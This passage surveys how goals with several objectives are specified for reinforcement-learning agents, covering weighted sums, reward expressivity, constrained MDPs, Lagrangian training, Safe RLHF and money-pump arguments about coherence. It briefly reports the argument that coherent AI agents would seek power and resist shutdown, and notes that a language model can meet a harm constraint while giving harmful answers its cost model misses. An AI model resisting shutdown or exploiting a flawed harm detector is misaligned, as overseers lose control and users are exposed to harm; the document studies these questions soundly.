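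Rodriguez-Soto starts from the weaker requirement. He calls a utility function "quasi-representative" if it has the same best policies as a given preference relation, even if it ranks the other policies differently. In a theorem for finite environments, he concludes that such a function exists under both SER and ESR for every preference relation that is complete and transitive and has at least one best policy at each state.

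The proof for SER is correct but, like the reward for a4, it assumes the answer. It finds the best vector of average returns at each state, assigns these vectors positive numbers in order of preference, and assigns 0 to every other vector, so constructing the function requires already knowing the best policies.

For ESR the theorem is false. Suppose a hospital has one dose of a medicine for two patients who need it equally. The possible outcomes are (1, 0) and (0, 1). The hospital considers a fair coin toss strictly better than giving the dose to either patient outright, and ranks all other lotteries by how close they come to even odds. These preferences are complete and transitive, and they have a best policy. But whatever utilities the two outcomes receive, the expected utility of the toss is their average, so at least one of the outright choices scores at least as high. The proof sets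 the expected utility of every policy except the best ones to 0, but these values can't be set independently because the utilities of the outcomes determine them all.

Under SER, the rule min(x, y) makes the fair coin toss the only optimal policy, and a designer can write the rule without first working out what the hospital should do.

### Large weights

Designers often imitate a strict priority by giving the constraint a very large weight. Suppose a delivery robot can choose among three routes. Safety is the probability that nobody is hurt, and the last column gives 10,000 × safety + task.

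| Route | Safety | Task | Weighted sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | 0.999 | 10 | 10,000 |
| Standard | 1.000 | 5 | 10,005 |
| Detour | 1.000 | 4 | 10,004 |

If safety has strict priority, the standard route is best. The direct route scores 5 higher on the task but 0.001 lower on safety, so a weighted sum also ranks the standard route first when the safety weight w is above 5,000 (0.001w > 5).

The same method works in any one finite environment. The agent has only finitely many deterministic policies, and every weighted sum is maximized by at least one of them. If δ is the smallest nonzero difference in safety between two of these policies, and D is the largest difference in task value, then any weight on safety above D/δ selects the lexicographic optimum.

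In another environment the weight may be too small. If the direct route reduces safety by only 0.0001, the robot needs a weight above 50,000 to avoid it. For any weight w, the robot will still take the unsafe route in an environment where doing so gains 5 units of task reward and loses less than 5/w of safety. A fixed weight would be enough everywhere if harm came only in whole units, actions had deterministic results, and task reward never exceeded a fixed limit. But when harm is probabilistic, differences in expected safety can be arbitrarily small, so no fixed weight is enough for every environment.

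Even in the first environment, the weighted sum does not reproduce the whole lexicographic order. A robot that takes the standard route nine times in ten and the direct route otherwise has a safety of 0.9999 and a weighted sum of 10,004.5. The weighted sum therefore ranks this robot above one that always takes the detour, although the detour is safer.

Whether this is a fault depends on what the designer wants. An agent with a weight of 10,000 accepts an extra one-in-100,000 risk of injury for 5 units of task. Many designers would want it to, since a strict priority would send the robot on a five-hour detour to avoid an even smaller risk. Choosing the weight is difficult in practice because the designer has to know the environment. Skalse and Abate note that she would need to know in advance the highest value each objective can reach. Rodriguez-Soto further relaxes his requirement to allow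 a utility function whose best policies come close to the preferred ones. He cites recent work that uses deep reinforcement learning to find such weights for lexicographic orders in environments too large for exact methods.

### Acceptable and unacceptable policies

A designer may have a view about which behaviour is acceptable but no full ranking in mind. *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (Abel, Dabney and colleagues, 2021) considers three ways to define a task: as a set of acceptable policies, as a partial ranking of policies, or as a partial ranking of sequences of states and actions. It proves that each way allows some tasks that no Markov reward can express.

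In one of their counterexamples, an agent passes through two rooms and turns left or right in each. The acceptable policies are the two that turn once each way. Let l₁ and r₁ be the rewards for turning left and right in the first room, and l₂ and r₂ the rewards in the second. The acceptable policies earn l₁ + r₂ and r₁ + l₂, while the unacceptable ones earn l₁ + l₂ and r₁ + r₂. Both pairs have the same total, so if the two acceptable policies are equally good, the unacceptable ones cannot both be worse. For similar reasons, a single reward function cannot express the task "always walk in the same direction".

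In another counterexample, the acceptable and unacceptable policies differ only in a state the agent never reaches. Both policies lead to the same behaviour, so their returns must be equal, which is hardly a defect of rewards.

A reward function can express some tasks only under a looser standard. Suppose the agent in the two rooms may do anything except turn right twice. If all three acceptable policies must be equally good, no reward function works. If they only have to be better than the unacceptable one, the designer can give a higher reward for turning left than for turning right in each room.

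Abel and colleagues also give an efficient algorithm that finds a suitable reward for a known finite environment, or determines that none exists. They ran it on random sets of acceptable policies, usually in environments with four states and three actions. In nearly every setting, some sets had no suitable reward, and the share without one grew as the acceptable policies differed more from one another. The failures therefore also occur outside specially constructed examples, although designers do not choose their tasks at random.

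They also prove that a task may have a suitable reward in each of several environments but no single reward that works in all of them. This resembles the problem with large weights. A designer who is unsure where her agent will operate may therefore be unable to write a suitable reward, even if she knows exactly what she wants.

Constraints can describe some tasks that rewards cannot. In the two rooms, the designer can require the expected number of left turns to be between 0.5 and 1.5. Both acceptable policies make one left turn and pass, while the unacceptable ones make two or none and fail. According to Skalse and Abate, Shuwa Miura proved in 2022 that constraints on several rewards are strictly more expressive than a single Markov reward for tasks of this type. The comparison favours constraints a little, because an acceptable policy only has to satisfy the constraints but must be optimal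 under a single reward. The constraint on left turns also permits an agent that tosses a coin in each room, even though that agent turns the same way twice half the time.

*On The Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) compares 17 ways of stating an objective, including Markov rewards, multi-objective rules and temporal logic, and partially orders them by what they can express. Rodriguez-Soto reports one of its results, that if agents may use only policies without memory, an SER rule can reproduce the policy order of any ESR rule, but an ESR rule cannot always reproduce the order of an SER rule. The first half of this result can hold only if the designer may also change the rewards. If the only rewards are compliance and autonomy, a4 and the toss between a3 and a5 have the same averages, so no SER rule can rank them differently, as the ESR formula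 does. A suitable SER rule can do so if the designer adds a reward that records how often the robot takes a4.

### Risk and possibility

A designer may want an agent to prefer a guaranteed return of 5 to an even chance of 11 or nothing, although the gamble has the higher average. Expected utility theory represents this preference with a concave function of the return. Skalse and Abate prove that adjusting the reward at each step cannot, in general, achieve the same effect. If the discount factor is at least 0.5 and two Markov rewards rank every conceivable sequence of states and actions the same way, then one return equals the other multiplied by a positive number, plus a constant. The two rewards therefore lead to the same attitude to risk.

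Suppose the discount factor is 0.5 and the agent can earn 0, 1 or 4 at each step. Earning 1 at every step gives a discounted total of 2, and so does earning 4 at the second step and nothing otherwise. To make the agent more cautious about large rewards, the designer replaces 4 with 2. The first sequence is still worth 2 but the second is now worth 1, so the change makes the agent prefer the first, even though neither sequence involves risk.

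The theorem covers every conceivable sequence, but a particular environment may allow only a few. If the agent's possible paths branch like a tree and never return to an earlier state, the designer can adjust the reward at the end of each branch to produce any desired function of the total. To do this, she needs a detailed map of the tree, and the reward will not work in a different tree.

The paper's modal tasks include instructions such as "always be able to return to the starting point", which the agent can obey without ever going back. Some alignment constraints, such as staying where an operator could still reach the off switch, have this form. In a known environment, the designer can list the states from which return is impossible and penalise them. But the list changes with the environment, so no ordinary reward expresses such an instruction in every environment, unless the instruction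 doesn't really depend on what is possible.

Skalse and Abate sketch an agent that would work out the list for itself. It would learn, as a side task, how well it could return to the start from each state, and its main reward would depend on what it learned. They have not built or tested the agent.

### The axioms behind the reward hypothesis

The computer scientist Richard Sutton proposed the reward hypothesis, the idea that all goals and purposes amount to maximising the expected total of a single reward. Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2023), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, set out the exact conditions under which it holds. They start with preferences over lotteries whose outcomes are finite histories of observations and actions. One policy is better than another if, from some step onwards, the agent always prefers the lottery that the first policy produces.

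If these preferences satisfy the four von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms, there is a utility u for every history, and the designer can always define a reward as the change in utility that each new step brings. However, this reward may depend on everything that has happened so far. For a Markov reward, the preferences must also satisfy a fifth axiom, temporal γ-indifference. In terms of utility, it requires that

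u(t, then A) − u(t, then B) = γ(t) × (u(A) − u(B))

where t is a first step, A and B are ways in which the history might continue, and γ(t) is a discount factor between 0 and 1 that may depend on t. In other words, a first step may shrink the differences between continuations, but it must shrink them all in the same proportion. Bowling and colleagues prove that a Markov reward with such a discount factor represents the preferences if and only if all five axioms hold.

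A reasonable constraint can violate the fifth axiom. Suppose the total penalty is 1 for one broken vase and 10 for two, while a delivered box is always worth 1. Before any accident, the difference in utility between breaking a vase and not breaking one is 1. After the first accident it is 9, while the difference for delivering a box is still 1. No single γ(t) for the first accident fits both differences. An ordinary utility function over histories still exists, but it cannot be written in the Markov form. The designer can repair this by including the number of broken vases in the agent's description of the state, so that the reward can depend on it.

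The problem is deeper for rules that limit an average, because they can violate independence, as the care robot's formula did under SER. Bowling and colleagues describe an agent that chooses L or R twice and receives two rewards.

| History | First reward | Second reward |
|---|---|---|
| LL | 1 | −1 |
| LR | 0 | −1 |
| RL | 1 | −1 |
| RR | 0 | 1 |

The agent should maximise the average of the first reward while keeping the average of the second at 0 or above. A fair coin toss between RL and RR gives averages of (0.5, 0), while LL gives (1, −1). The agent prefers the toss because LL violates the constraint. Now mix each option 50/50 with RR. The toss becomes (0.25, 0.5) and LL becomes (0.5, 0). Both are allowed, so the agent now prefers the LL mixture for its higher first reward, reversing its preference. A better description of the state doesn't help, because no utility function over histories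 can represent these preferences.

Such a rule can also violate continuity. The paper's example mistakenly treats RR as forbidden, although RR satisfies the limit, but the example works if LL is the forbidden option instead. The toss between RL and RR is better than the toss between LR and RR, which is allowed but earns nothing on the first reward, and both are better than LL. Adding any chance of LL to the best option brings the average second reward below 0, so no mix of the two is exactly as good as the middle option.

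*The syntax and semantics of goals* (2026) points out that Bowling and colleagues derive preferences over policies from preferences over histories in a natural way, but not the only possible one. It also treats expressive power as one of several questions about how to state a goal. Markov rewards are popular in large part because they suit dynamic programming, which calculates the value of a state from the values of the states that may follow it. Most planning and learning methods rely on that calculation.

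## Maximising one objective under limits on the others

A hospital could tell a delivery robot to make as many deliveries as possible while keeping its collision rate below a limit. This instruction gives the robot one objective to maximise and turns the rest into requirements, so nobody has to decide how many deliveries a collision is worth. The standard model for such problems is the constrained Markov decision process (constrained MDP), which has several rewards r₀, r₁, …, rₙ. If V(rᵢ) is a policy's expected return on reward i, the agent's problem is

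maximise V(r₀) subject to V(rᵢ) ≥ θᵢ for i = 1, …, n

where the designer sets each threshold θᵢ. If some policy meets every threshold, a thresholded lexicographic order with the requirements on top selects the same policy. If none does, that order still picks a policy, but the constrained problem has no solution.

Thresholds are easiest to choose when they limit a familiar quantity. In *Direct Behavior Specification via Constrained RL*, Roy, Girgis and colleagues use costs that are 1 when an unwanted event occurs and 0 otherwise. After rescaling, the expected return of such a cost is roughly the share of time the event occupies, so the designer can require that an agent be within a metre of a person at most 1 per cent of the time. They argue that the usual alternative, adding a term to a single reward for every new requirement, scales badly as tasks become more complex.

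### A two-state example

*Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* (Szepesvári, 2020) gives an example small enough to solve by hand. An agent starts on the left or the right. It can stay or move right when on the left, but can only stay when on the right. The example has two rewards, labelled here as task and safety.

| State and action | Task reward | Safety reward |
|---|---|---|
| Left, stay | 0 | 0 |
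| Left, move right | 1 | −1 |
| Right, stay | 1 | 1 |

Suppose the discount factor is 0, so that only the first step counts. The agent starts on the left with probability 0.75, and its average safety reward must be at least 0. If it stays on the left with probability p, its expected returns are

V(task) = 0.75(1 − p) + 0.25 = 1 − 0.75p

V(safety) = −0.75(1 − p) + 0.25 = 0.75p − 0.5

The safety constraint requires p to be at least 2/3. Because the task return falls as p rises, the best policy stays with probability exactly 2/3 and earns 0.5. Without randomising, the agent can satisfy the constraint only by always staying, which earns 0.25. Always moving right earns 1, but its average safety reward of −0.5 breaks the constraint.

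The best policy satisfies the constraint only on average. The agent's safety reward averages −1/3 when it starts on the left, but it earns 1 when it starts on the right, which makes up for this. One run in four ends with a safety reward of −1.

The agent's behaviour on the left therefore depends on how often it starts on the right. If it starts on the left with probability 0.9, it must stay there with probability 8/9. If it starts on the left with probability 0.5, it can always move right, even though the move is just as unsafe. For the constraint to hold from each starting state separately, the agent must always stay on the left, which gives a task return of 0.25.

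She can also stop good cases from offsetting bad ones by giving a reward of −1 for every violation and 0 otherwise, and setting the threshold at 0. No run can then score above 0, so the average reaches 0 only if violations never happen. In the example, changing the safety reward on the right from 1 to 0 has this effect, and again the agent must always stay on the left.

### Occupancy measures

Larger problems need a systematic method, which starts from the list of expected times that Skalse and Abate use to describe a policy, one for each state and action. This list is an occupancy measure when it is scaled so that its entries add up to 1. For the best policy above, the entries are 0.5 for staying on the left, 0.25 for moving right and 0.25 for staying on the right. Multiplying each entry by its reward and adding the results gives a task return of 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.5 and a safety return of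 −0.25 + 0.25 = 0.

Some lists are impossible, because an agent can spend time in a state only if it starts there or arrives from somewhere. If x is the list and μ(s) the probability of starting in state s, every state must satisfy

Σₐ x(s, a) = (1 − γ)μ(s) + γ Σ P(s | s′, a′) x(s′, a′)

The last sum covers every state s′ and action a′ from which the agent might arrive. These equations, the objective and the constraints are all linear in x, so the problem is a linear programme, which standard software solves efficiently. Dividing the solution's value for each action by the total for its state then gives the policy. On the left, staying accounts for 0.5 of a total of 0.75, so the agent stays with probability 2/3.

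The best policy needs no memory, and with n constraints it has to randomise in at most n states. Some designers would still prefer a deterministic policy because, as Szepesvári notes, a company may struggle to justify a website or a car whose behaviour depends on chance. But even finding out whether any deterministic policy meets the constraints is NP-hard, so no known algorithm is fast on all large cases.

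Eugene Feinberg's proof turns the question into one about touring N towns. The agent earns 1 each time it leaves its home town, so a fixed route that comes back home every m steps has a return of 1/(1 − γᵐ). Two constraints, an upper and a lower bound, can force the return to equal 1/(1 − γᴺ). A deterministic policy meets both only if its route visits every town exactly once before coming back home, and finding such a route is a famously hard problem.

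### Why a fixed price fails

The usual way to handle constraints during learning is to put a price on them. Each constraint gets a Lagrange multiplier λᵢ, a number that is never negative, and the agent maximises the Lagrangian

L = V(r₀) + Σ λᵢ(V(rᵢ) − θᵢ)

For fixed multipliers, this is an ordinary MDP with the single reward r₀ + Σ λᵢrᵢ, which a standard algorithm can solve. In the two-state example, the result depends on λ as follows.

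| Multiplier | Best policy on the left | Task return | Safety return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 1 | Always move right | 1 | −0.5 |
| Exactly 1 | Any policy | 0.25 to 1 | −0.5 to 0.25 |
| Above 1 | Always stay | 0.25 | 0.25 |

With a multiplier of 1, the merged reward is 0 for staying on the left and 1 − 1 = 0 for moving right, so the policy the designer wants earns the same reward as others that break the constraint. Any other multiplier makes the desired policy worse than one of the two extremes.

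Szepesvári calls the hope of merging the rewards in this way the "scalarization fallacy". If every solution to the constrained problem is a randomised policy, no merged reward can single out even the best policy, for the same reason that none could single out the care robot's coin toss.

Only the desired policy, p = 2/3, gives a Lagrangian of 0.5 whatever the multiplier. For every other p, changing the multiplier in one direction would lower the Lagrangian. Szepesvári compares this to rock, paper, scissors, where every strategy does equally well against an opponent who chooses each move a third of the time, but only the even mixture remains safe if the opponent changes tactics.

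### The zero duality gap

A theorem about constrained MDPs appears to contradict all this. For any multiplier, the maximum of the Lagrangian is an upper bound on the return of any policy that meets the constraints, because the added term cannot be negative for such a policy. In the two-state example, this bound is 1 − 0.5λ when λ is below 1 and 0.25 + 0.25λ when it is above. The bound is lowest at λ = 1, where it equals 0.5, the return of the best constrained policy. The duality gap is the difference between the lowest bound and the best constrained return, so here it is zero.

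*Constrained Reinforcement Learning Has Zero Duality Gap* (Paternain, Chamon and colleagues, 2019) proved that the gap is always zero if the rewards are bounded and some policy does strictly better than every threshold. The proof relies on the fact that any weighted average of two occupancy measures is itself the occupancy measure of some policy, so for any weighted average of two policies' returns, there is a policy that achieves it. When the agent may randomise and only average returns matter, the Pareto front therefore has no hollows like the one that kept weighted sums from finding the care robot's compromises. The gap is also nearly zero when policies are represented by neural networks that can closely approximate any policy.

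The 2019 paper treats the constrained problem and its Lagrangian version as equivalent, and concludes that algorithms which adjust the multipliers converge to the best policy. Two years later, the same four researchers showed in *State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Calvo-Fullana, Paternain and colleagues, 2021) that this is not true in general. They explain that a zero duality gap means the two problems have the same best value. Every solution to the constrained problem is also a best policy for the Lagrangian version at the right multipliers, but other policies may be too, and choosing among them can be as hard as the original problem.

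In their main example, an agent has to monitor two regions, spending at least a third of its time in each and as much of the rest as possible at a base between them. From the base it has to go to one of the regions, and from a region it can stay or go back to the base. Choosing between its two options with a fair coin at every step divides its time equally among the three places, which is the best possible result. But no fixed multipliers lead the agent to do this. If both multipliers are below 1, it returns to base as often as it can. If either is above 1, it stays in the region with the higher multiplier. If both equal 1, all three places give the same reward and every policy is equally good.

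The duality gap can reappear when the designer is unsure how the environment works. *Rectified Robust Policy Optimization for Model-Uncertain Constrained Reinforcement Learning without Strong Duality* (2025) considers agents that must plan for the worst case over a range of transition probabilities. It gives an example in which the gap is above zero but disappears when the range shrinks to a single value. With such a gap, even the best multiplier gives the wrong value as well as an ambiguous policy.

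### A multiplier that keeps moving

Primal–dual methods alternate between improving the policy and adjusting the multiplier. A common rule for the adjustment is

λ ← max(0, λ − η(V(r₁) − θ₁))

where η is a step size. The price rises when the agent violates the constraint and falls when the agent does better than the constraint requires.

Suppose the agent in the two-state example finds its best policy after every adjustment, and η is 0.2. When λ is below 1, the agent moves right, its safety return is −0.5 and λ rises by 0.1. When λ is above 1, the agent stays, its safety return is 0.25 and λ falls by 0.05. Over many rounds these changes cancel out, so the agent stays in two rounds out of three. The average of its policies is the correct policy, but the agent never follows it in any round. If training stops at an arbitrary round, the designer gets an agent that either always moves right and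 breaks the constraint, or always stays and earns half of what it could.

One remedy is to store all the policies and choose one at random for each run, but this is impractical with large neural networks. Another is to adjust the multiplier faster than the policy. In a simulation with one state and two actions, Szepesvári found that only the more slowly adjusted quantity converged, yet nearly all the papers he knew of adjusted the policy faster. He also found the convergence worryingly slow and had not seen a complete proof that the method works.

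Calvo-Fullana and colleagues instead continue to adjust the multiplier after training. They add it to the agent's description of the state and train one policy to act at every value of the multiplier. In use, the agent acts for a while, compares its rewards with the requirements, adjusts the multiplier and continues. They prove that, under mild conditions, the agent's long-run averages meet the constraints with probability 1, and its main reward is within a small distance of the best possible, which shrinks in proportion to the step size.

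In the monitoring task, the multiplier for a region records how far the agent has fallen behind on its visits there, so memory does the work of a coin. A fixed timetable would also succeed, for example two steps in the first region, one at base, two in the second region and one at base. In a larger test, an agent moved around a square with four regions that required at least 20, 15, 10 and 5 per cent of its time. It met all four requirements in each of 100 runs of 200,000 steps. (It had no other task to pursue, so the test says little about how much performance the constraints cost.)

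An agent of this kind must keep measuring its constraints after deployment. Vamplew and Foale found the same practical difficulty with agents that track past rewards. The agent also compensates for violations by being more cautious later, which suits a patrol but does not help someone the robot has already injured.

Constrained problems are one kind of convex MDP, in which the agent minimises a convex function of its occupancy measure. A function is convex if its value at a mixture is never above the average of its values at the parts. Other convex MDPs include exploring an environment as evenly as possible and spending time in each situation as an expert does. Zahavy, Desjardins and colleagues (2021) prove in *Reward is Enough for Convex MDPs* that for some of these problems, no fixed Markov reward has the same set of best policies as the original goal. Exploring evenly is one example, because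 it may require randomising.

The proposed method is a game in which one algorithm sets the reward and a standard reinforcement learner tries to maximise it. After each round, the first algorithm changes the reward in response to what the learner did. For suitable algorithms, the average of the learner's policies over K rounds approaches the solution with an error that shrinks like 1/√K. Reward is therefore "enough" in the sense that ordinary learning algorithms can solve each round, but a designer could not write down one reward at the start and leave it unchanged.

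### Safe RLHF

Developers of language models have used the same method to limit harmful answers. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare pairs of responses. Developers train a reward model to predict these preferences, then train the language model to produce responses that the reward model scores highly. A single preference has to cover both helpfulness and harmlessness, which conflict when a user asks for something dangerous.

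*Safe RLHF* (Dai, Pan and colleagues, 2023) separated helpfulness from harmlessness. Crowdworkers ranked responses separately on each, and labelled a response safe only if it posed no risk in any of 14 categories, such as violence, fraud and privacy violations. One model learned a helpfulness reward R from these data, and another learned a cost C, positive for harmful responses and negative for harmless ones.

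Crowdworkers agreed with one another more often when they judged helpfulness and safety separately (69.00 and 66.53 per cent of comparisons, respectively) than when they gave one overall preference (61.65 per cent). This is modest evidence for Vamplew and colleagues' untested claim that several rewards are easier to specify than one.

The original goal was to maximise average helpfulness while keeping the cost of every response at or below 0. Because reinforcement learning cannot easily guarantee that, Dai and colleagues replaced it with a limit on the average:

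maximise E[R] subject to E[C] + d ≤ 0

where a larger d leaves a larger safety margin. A moving average of the cost determined whether λ rose or fell during training. They applied the method three times to Alpaca-7B, a small open model, with d set to 0 in the first round and 3 in the other two. From the second round, they added prompts that researchers had written to provoke harmful answers.

On Dai and colleagues' evaluation prompts, the share of responses that crowdworkers judged harmful fell from 53.08 to 2.45 per cent. Human judges also compared the models in pairs, and the researchers converted the results into Elo ratings, which are also used to rank chess players. The final model scored about 364 points higher than the original for helpfulness and 238 points higher for harmlessness.

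They also trained models with seven fixed weights on the cost: 0.01, 0.5, 1, 2, 5, 10 and 100. The extreme weights improved one objective but worsened the other. The weights of 1 and 2 balanced the two better, but did worse than the moving multiplier when GPT-4 judged the responses.

This experiment doesn't show that every fixed weight must fail, because RLHF usually includes a feature that removes the ties in the two-state example. Training penalises the language model for moving away from its original response probabilities, by an amount β times a measure called the KL divergence. In theory, each multiplier then has exactly one best policy, which gives a response y to a prompt x a probability proportional to

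π₀(y | x) e^((R − λC)/β)

where π₀ is the original model. Suppose the agent in the two-state example originally stays on the left half the time, and β is 0.1. A fixed multiplier of about 1.07 now makes staying with probability 2/3 the only best policy. But the choice is delicate, since a multiplier of 0.9 gives a probability of 0.27 and one of 1.2 gives 0.88. The seven weights included nothing between 1 and 2, so the moving multiplier may simply have found a better value than a coarse search did.

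The constraint's effectiveness also depends on how well the cost model detects harm. A cost model trained on data from all three rounds correctly classified about 86 per cent of test responses as safe or unsafe. A language model can therefore satisfy the constraint while producing harmful responses that the cost model classifies as safe.

### From average harm to individual responses

Limiting the average harm, rather than the harm of each response, again lets harmless responses offset harmful ones. Suppose three responses have harm scores C of −4, −1 and 3. Their average is about −0.67, which satisfies a limit of 0 even though the third response is harmful. *Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization* (2024) calls this "safety compensation". Its method, RePO, replaces C with max(C, 0), so that harmless responses count as 0, and requires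 the average to be 0. The three scores become 0, 0 and 3, which average 1, so the model fails the requirement.

In the last steps of training, about a third of the responses in each batch were still unsafe under Safe RLHF, but only a few were under RePO. A limit on average harm can therefore leave many individual responses unsafe. The 2.45 per cent that Dai and colleagues report for Safe RLHF does not contradict this, because it comes from a separate set of prompts after three rounds of training.

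Under the stricter constraint, no policy can do strictly better than the limit, because max(C, 0) is never negative. The zero-gap theorem's condition therefore fails. With a KL penalty, any finite multiplier also leaves some probability on every response the original model might have given, so training can make harmful responses rarer but cannot rule them out.

*Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) keeps a limit on the average but replaces the moving multiplier with a fixed penalty that applies only when the model exceeds the limit. A penalty of this kind also solves the two-state example. If the agent loses 2 points for each unit by which its average safety reward falls below 0, its score is

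1 − 0.75p − 2 max(0, 0.5 − 0.75p)

This score is 0 if the agent always moves right, 0.25 if it always stays and 0.5 at p = 2/3, which is now the only best policy. Any fixed penalty above 1 gives the same best policy. A fixed weight can therefore enforce the constraint if the penalty is a non-linear function of the average. No single Markov reward produces this score, because the penalty depends on what the agent does across all its runs.

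Other successors address uncertainty about whether the trained model meets its limit. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025) points out that Safe RLHF doesn't formally guarantee this, and uses a framework that does so with high probability. The guarantee still covers average harm, so a model could almost certainly meet the limit and still sometimes give a dangerous answer. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) describes RAD, a 2026 method that constrains the whole distribution of harm, which should make it harder for many harmless responses to offset a few very harmful ones.

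Researchers have also tried to make training more stable. *Provable Last-Iterate Convergence for Multi-Objective Safe LLM Alignment via Optimistic Primal-Dual* (2026) adds a correction to each update of the policy and the multiplier to damp their oscillation. The correction is meant to make the final model approach the solution, rather than an average over all the models produced in training. According to the paper, earlier analyses assume that training can reach the exact best distribution of responses, which a large neural network may be unable to represent.

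Computation is another concern, because Safe RLHF has to train a reward model, a cost model and the language model. *Provably Convergent Primal-Dual DPO for Constrained LLM Alignment* (2025) presents a method that learns directly from people's comparisons and trains two models instead of three. The paper also proves bounds on how far the result can fall short of the best reward and exceed the cost limit. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* leaves the language model unchanged and applies the trade-off between reward and cost while the model generates a response. *Safe RLHF-V* (2025) extends Safe RLHF to models that handle more than text and keeps the same rule for updating the multiplier.

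## Whether a coherent agent needs a single utility function

Several of the rules described so far violate an axiom of expected utility theory. A well-known objection to any agent that follows such a rule is that someone could offer it a series of trades, each of which it would accept, that together are sure to leave it worse off. According to this objection, a capable agent would avoid such losses, so it would end up maximising the expected value of a single utility function, whatever its designers intended.

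The philosopher Elliott Thornley examined this argument in a 2023 post, *There are no coherence theorems*. AI safety researchers had used it for about fifteen years, often adding that the resulting agents would seek power and resist shutdown. They cited "coherence theorems" as proof that an agent must either maximise expected utility or risk choosing a dominated strategy, meaning one that is worse than another in some way the agent cares about and better in none. Thornley found that none of the cited theorems proves this. The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem does not concern losses. Dutch book arguments show how a bookmaker can exploit someone with inconsistent probabilities, so they constrain beliefs but not preferences. The complete class theorem does concern dominated strategies, but it assumes that the agent's preferences are complete and transitive.

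A commenter on the post replied with a small theorem that if an agent can put a price on every switch between two situations, and no circular series of switches makes it pay, then its preferences cannot be circular. However, an agent that can price every switch already has complete preferences, and the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem requires more than the absence of circular preferences. The two writers eventually agreed on the mathematics and disagreed only about whether earlier authors had made a mistake.

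Without a general theorem, the objection needs a separate argument for each of the four axioms. *Money-Pump Arguments* (Gustafsson, 2022) gives one for each, but the arguments differ in strength.

| Agent | Axiom it violates | What a trader can obtain |
|---|---|---|
| Allows slack on an objective | Transitivity | A certain loss for the agent |
| Applies a non-linear rule to averages (SER) | Independence | A certain loss, if the agent reconsiders at each step |
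| Ranks objectives strictly | Continuity | A fixed payment for removing a tiny risk |
| Leaves conflicts between objectives unresolved | Completeness | A possible loss, which the agent can avoid without acting against its preferences |

### Preferences that run in a circle

Gustafsson's opening example is a job candidate in 1955 who prefers an assistant professorship at $6,000 to a full professorship at $5,000, because it pays much more. She prefers an associate professorship at $5,500 to the assistant post, and the full professorship to the associate post, because each step up brings more prestige for slightly less money. The dean charges her $20 for each swap. After three swaps she has her original contract back and has lost $60. Philosophers call such a scheme a money pump.

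A candidate who knew all the offers in advance would stop before the last swap, so Gustafsson constructs a version that also works against a candidate with foresight. The dean first offers to let her keep the full professorship for $20. If she refuses, he will offer the associate post, and if she refuses that, the assistant post. She can predict that she would accept the assistant post if she reached the last offer, so she would accept the associate post before it. Refusing the first offer therefore leads to the associate post, which she likes less than the full professorship minus $20. She pays the $20 immediately, although she could have kept her contract for free by refusing every offer.

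The slack rule can make an agent's preferences cyclic. Suppose the care robot allows a slack of 0.3 on autonomy and compares its actions two at a time. It prefers a3 to a2, a4 to a3, a5 to a4 and a1 to a5, because each switch lowers autonomy by at most 0.3 and increases compliance. But it prefers a2 to a1, because a1 leaves the patient no autonomy. A trader who took 0.01 of compliance for each swap could lead the robot from a2 through all the other actions and back to a2, with 0.05 less compliance. The robot avoids this loss if it chooses once from the full list, but many agents receive their options one after another.

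### Averages and independence

The same robot is vulnerable in another way if it applies the formula 10 × min(autonomy, 0.5) + compliance to average results. Suppose it plans to toss a coin and take a1 on heads and a2 on tails, which scores 5.75. A trader offers to lock in this plan in exchange for 0.1 of compliance, which the robot gives up however the coin lands. If the robot refuses and the coin lands tails, the trader will let it switch from a2 to a4 and take nothing in exchange.

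After tails, the robot would switch, because a4 scores 5.7 and a2 scores 5.5. It can foresee that this would leave it with a toss between a1 and a4, which scores only 3.35, so it pays the fee and gets 5.65. It could have had 5.75 by refusing the fee and then the switch. Gustafsson uses a scheme of this form against violations of independence in general, and a related one against the ticket choices that Allais described.

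Such losses can occur without a trader. In Space Traders, the standard learner usually settled on a needlessly slow plan because it also reapplied its rule partway through a mission and made its earlier choice to fit the later one.

An agent can avoid the loss by choosing a whole plan at the start and keeping to it, which philosophers call resolute choice. Gustafsson rejects this defence. Once the coin has landed tails, the robot prefers a4, so taking a2 would go against its preference. The robot also can't claim that its plan removed the option of switching, because people can break plans they have made.

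This reply is more persuasive about people than about software. A designer can judge policies by their average results from the starting state, as the methods for constrained MDPs do, and install the best one. After tails, the robot takes a2 because its policy prescribes it, without comparing the two actions again. The money pump therefore counts against SER agents that reconsider at every step, but much less against agents that follow a policy fixed in advance.

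### Strict priority and continuity

For continuity, Gustafsson offers only what he calls "almost" a money pump. Suppose a hospital robot gives safety strict priority over its task. It will give up a unit of task performance to remove any risk of injury, even one in a trillion, so a trader could take that unit in return for almost nothing.

However, the payment removes a risk that the robot considers more important than any amount of task performance, and the robot could not have removed that risk for free. Gustafsson concedes that the principle behind this argument may be less plausible than the principle against paying for something one could keep. He also objects that such an agent would pay any finite amount for an arbitrarily small improvement, which is similar to the earlier objection about the five-hour detour. This is a good reason not to build some robots, but it does not show that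 they would suffer a guaranteed loss.

An agent that follows a strict ranking of average utilities satisfies the other three axioms, so the money pumps against those axioms do not work on it. By Hausner's theorem, it consistently maximises an ordered list of expected utilities. It therefore has no single utility function but is not exploitable in the usual sense, which refutes the general claim that coherence requires one.

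The thresholded version does not have this protection, because it also violates independence when the agent applies the threshold to average safety.

### Incomplete preferences

An agent with several objectives violates completeness if it has no rule for settling some of the conflicts between them. Philosophers say such an agent has a preferential gap between two options when it neither prefers one to the other nor is indifferent between them.

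Unlike indifference, a preferential gap can persist when one option improves slightly. Someone who is indifferent between two pots of $10 will choose whichever pot gets an extra dollar. In Thornley's example of a gap, a person who cannot decide between a Fabergé egg and a long-lost wedding album may still be unable to decide when the egg comes with a dollar.

In 1962 Robert Aumann investigated what remains of utility theory without completeness. He showed that, under conditions close to the remaining axioms, there is still a single utility function that gives the higher number to whichever option the agent strictly prefers. But the function also ranks pairs that the agent leaves unranked, so nobody could recover the gaps from it. Juan Dubra, Fabio Maccheroni and Efe Ok gave an exact representation in 2004, which uses a set 𝒰 of utility functions:

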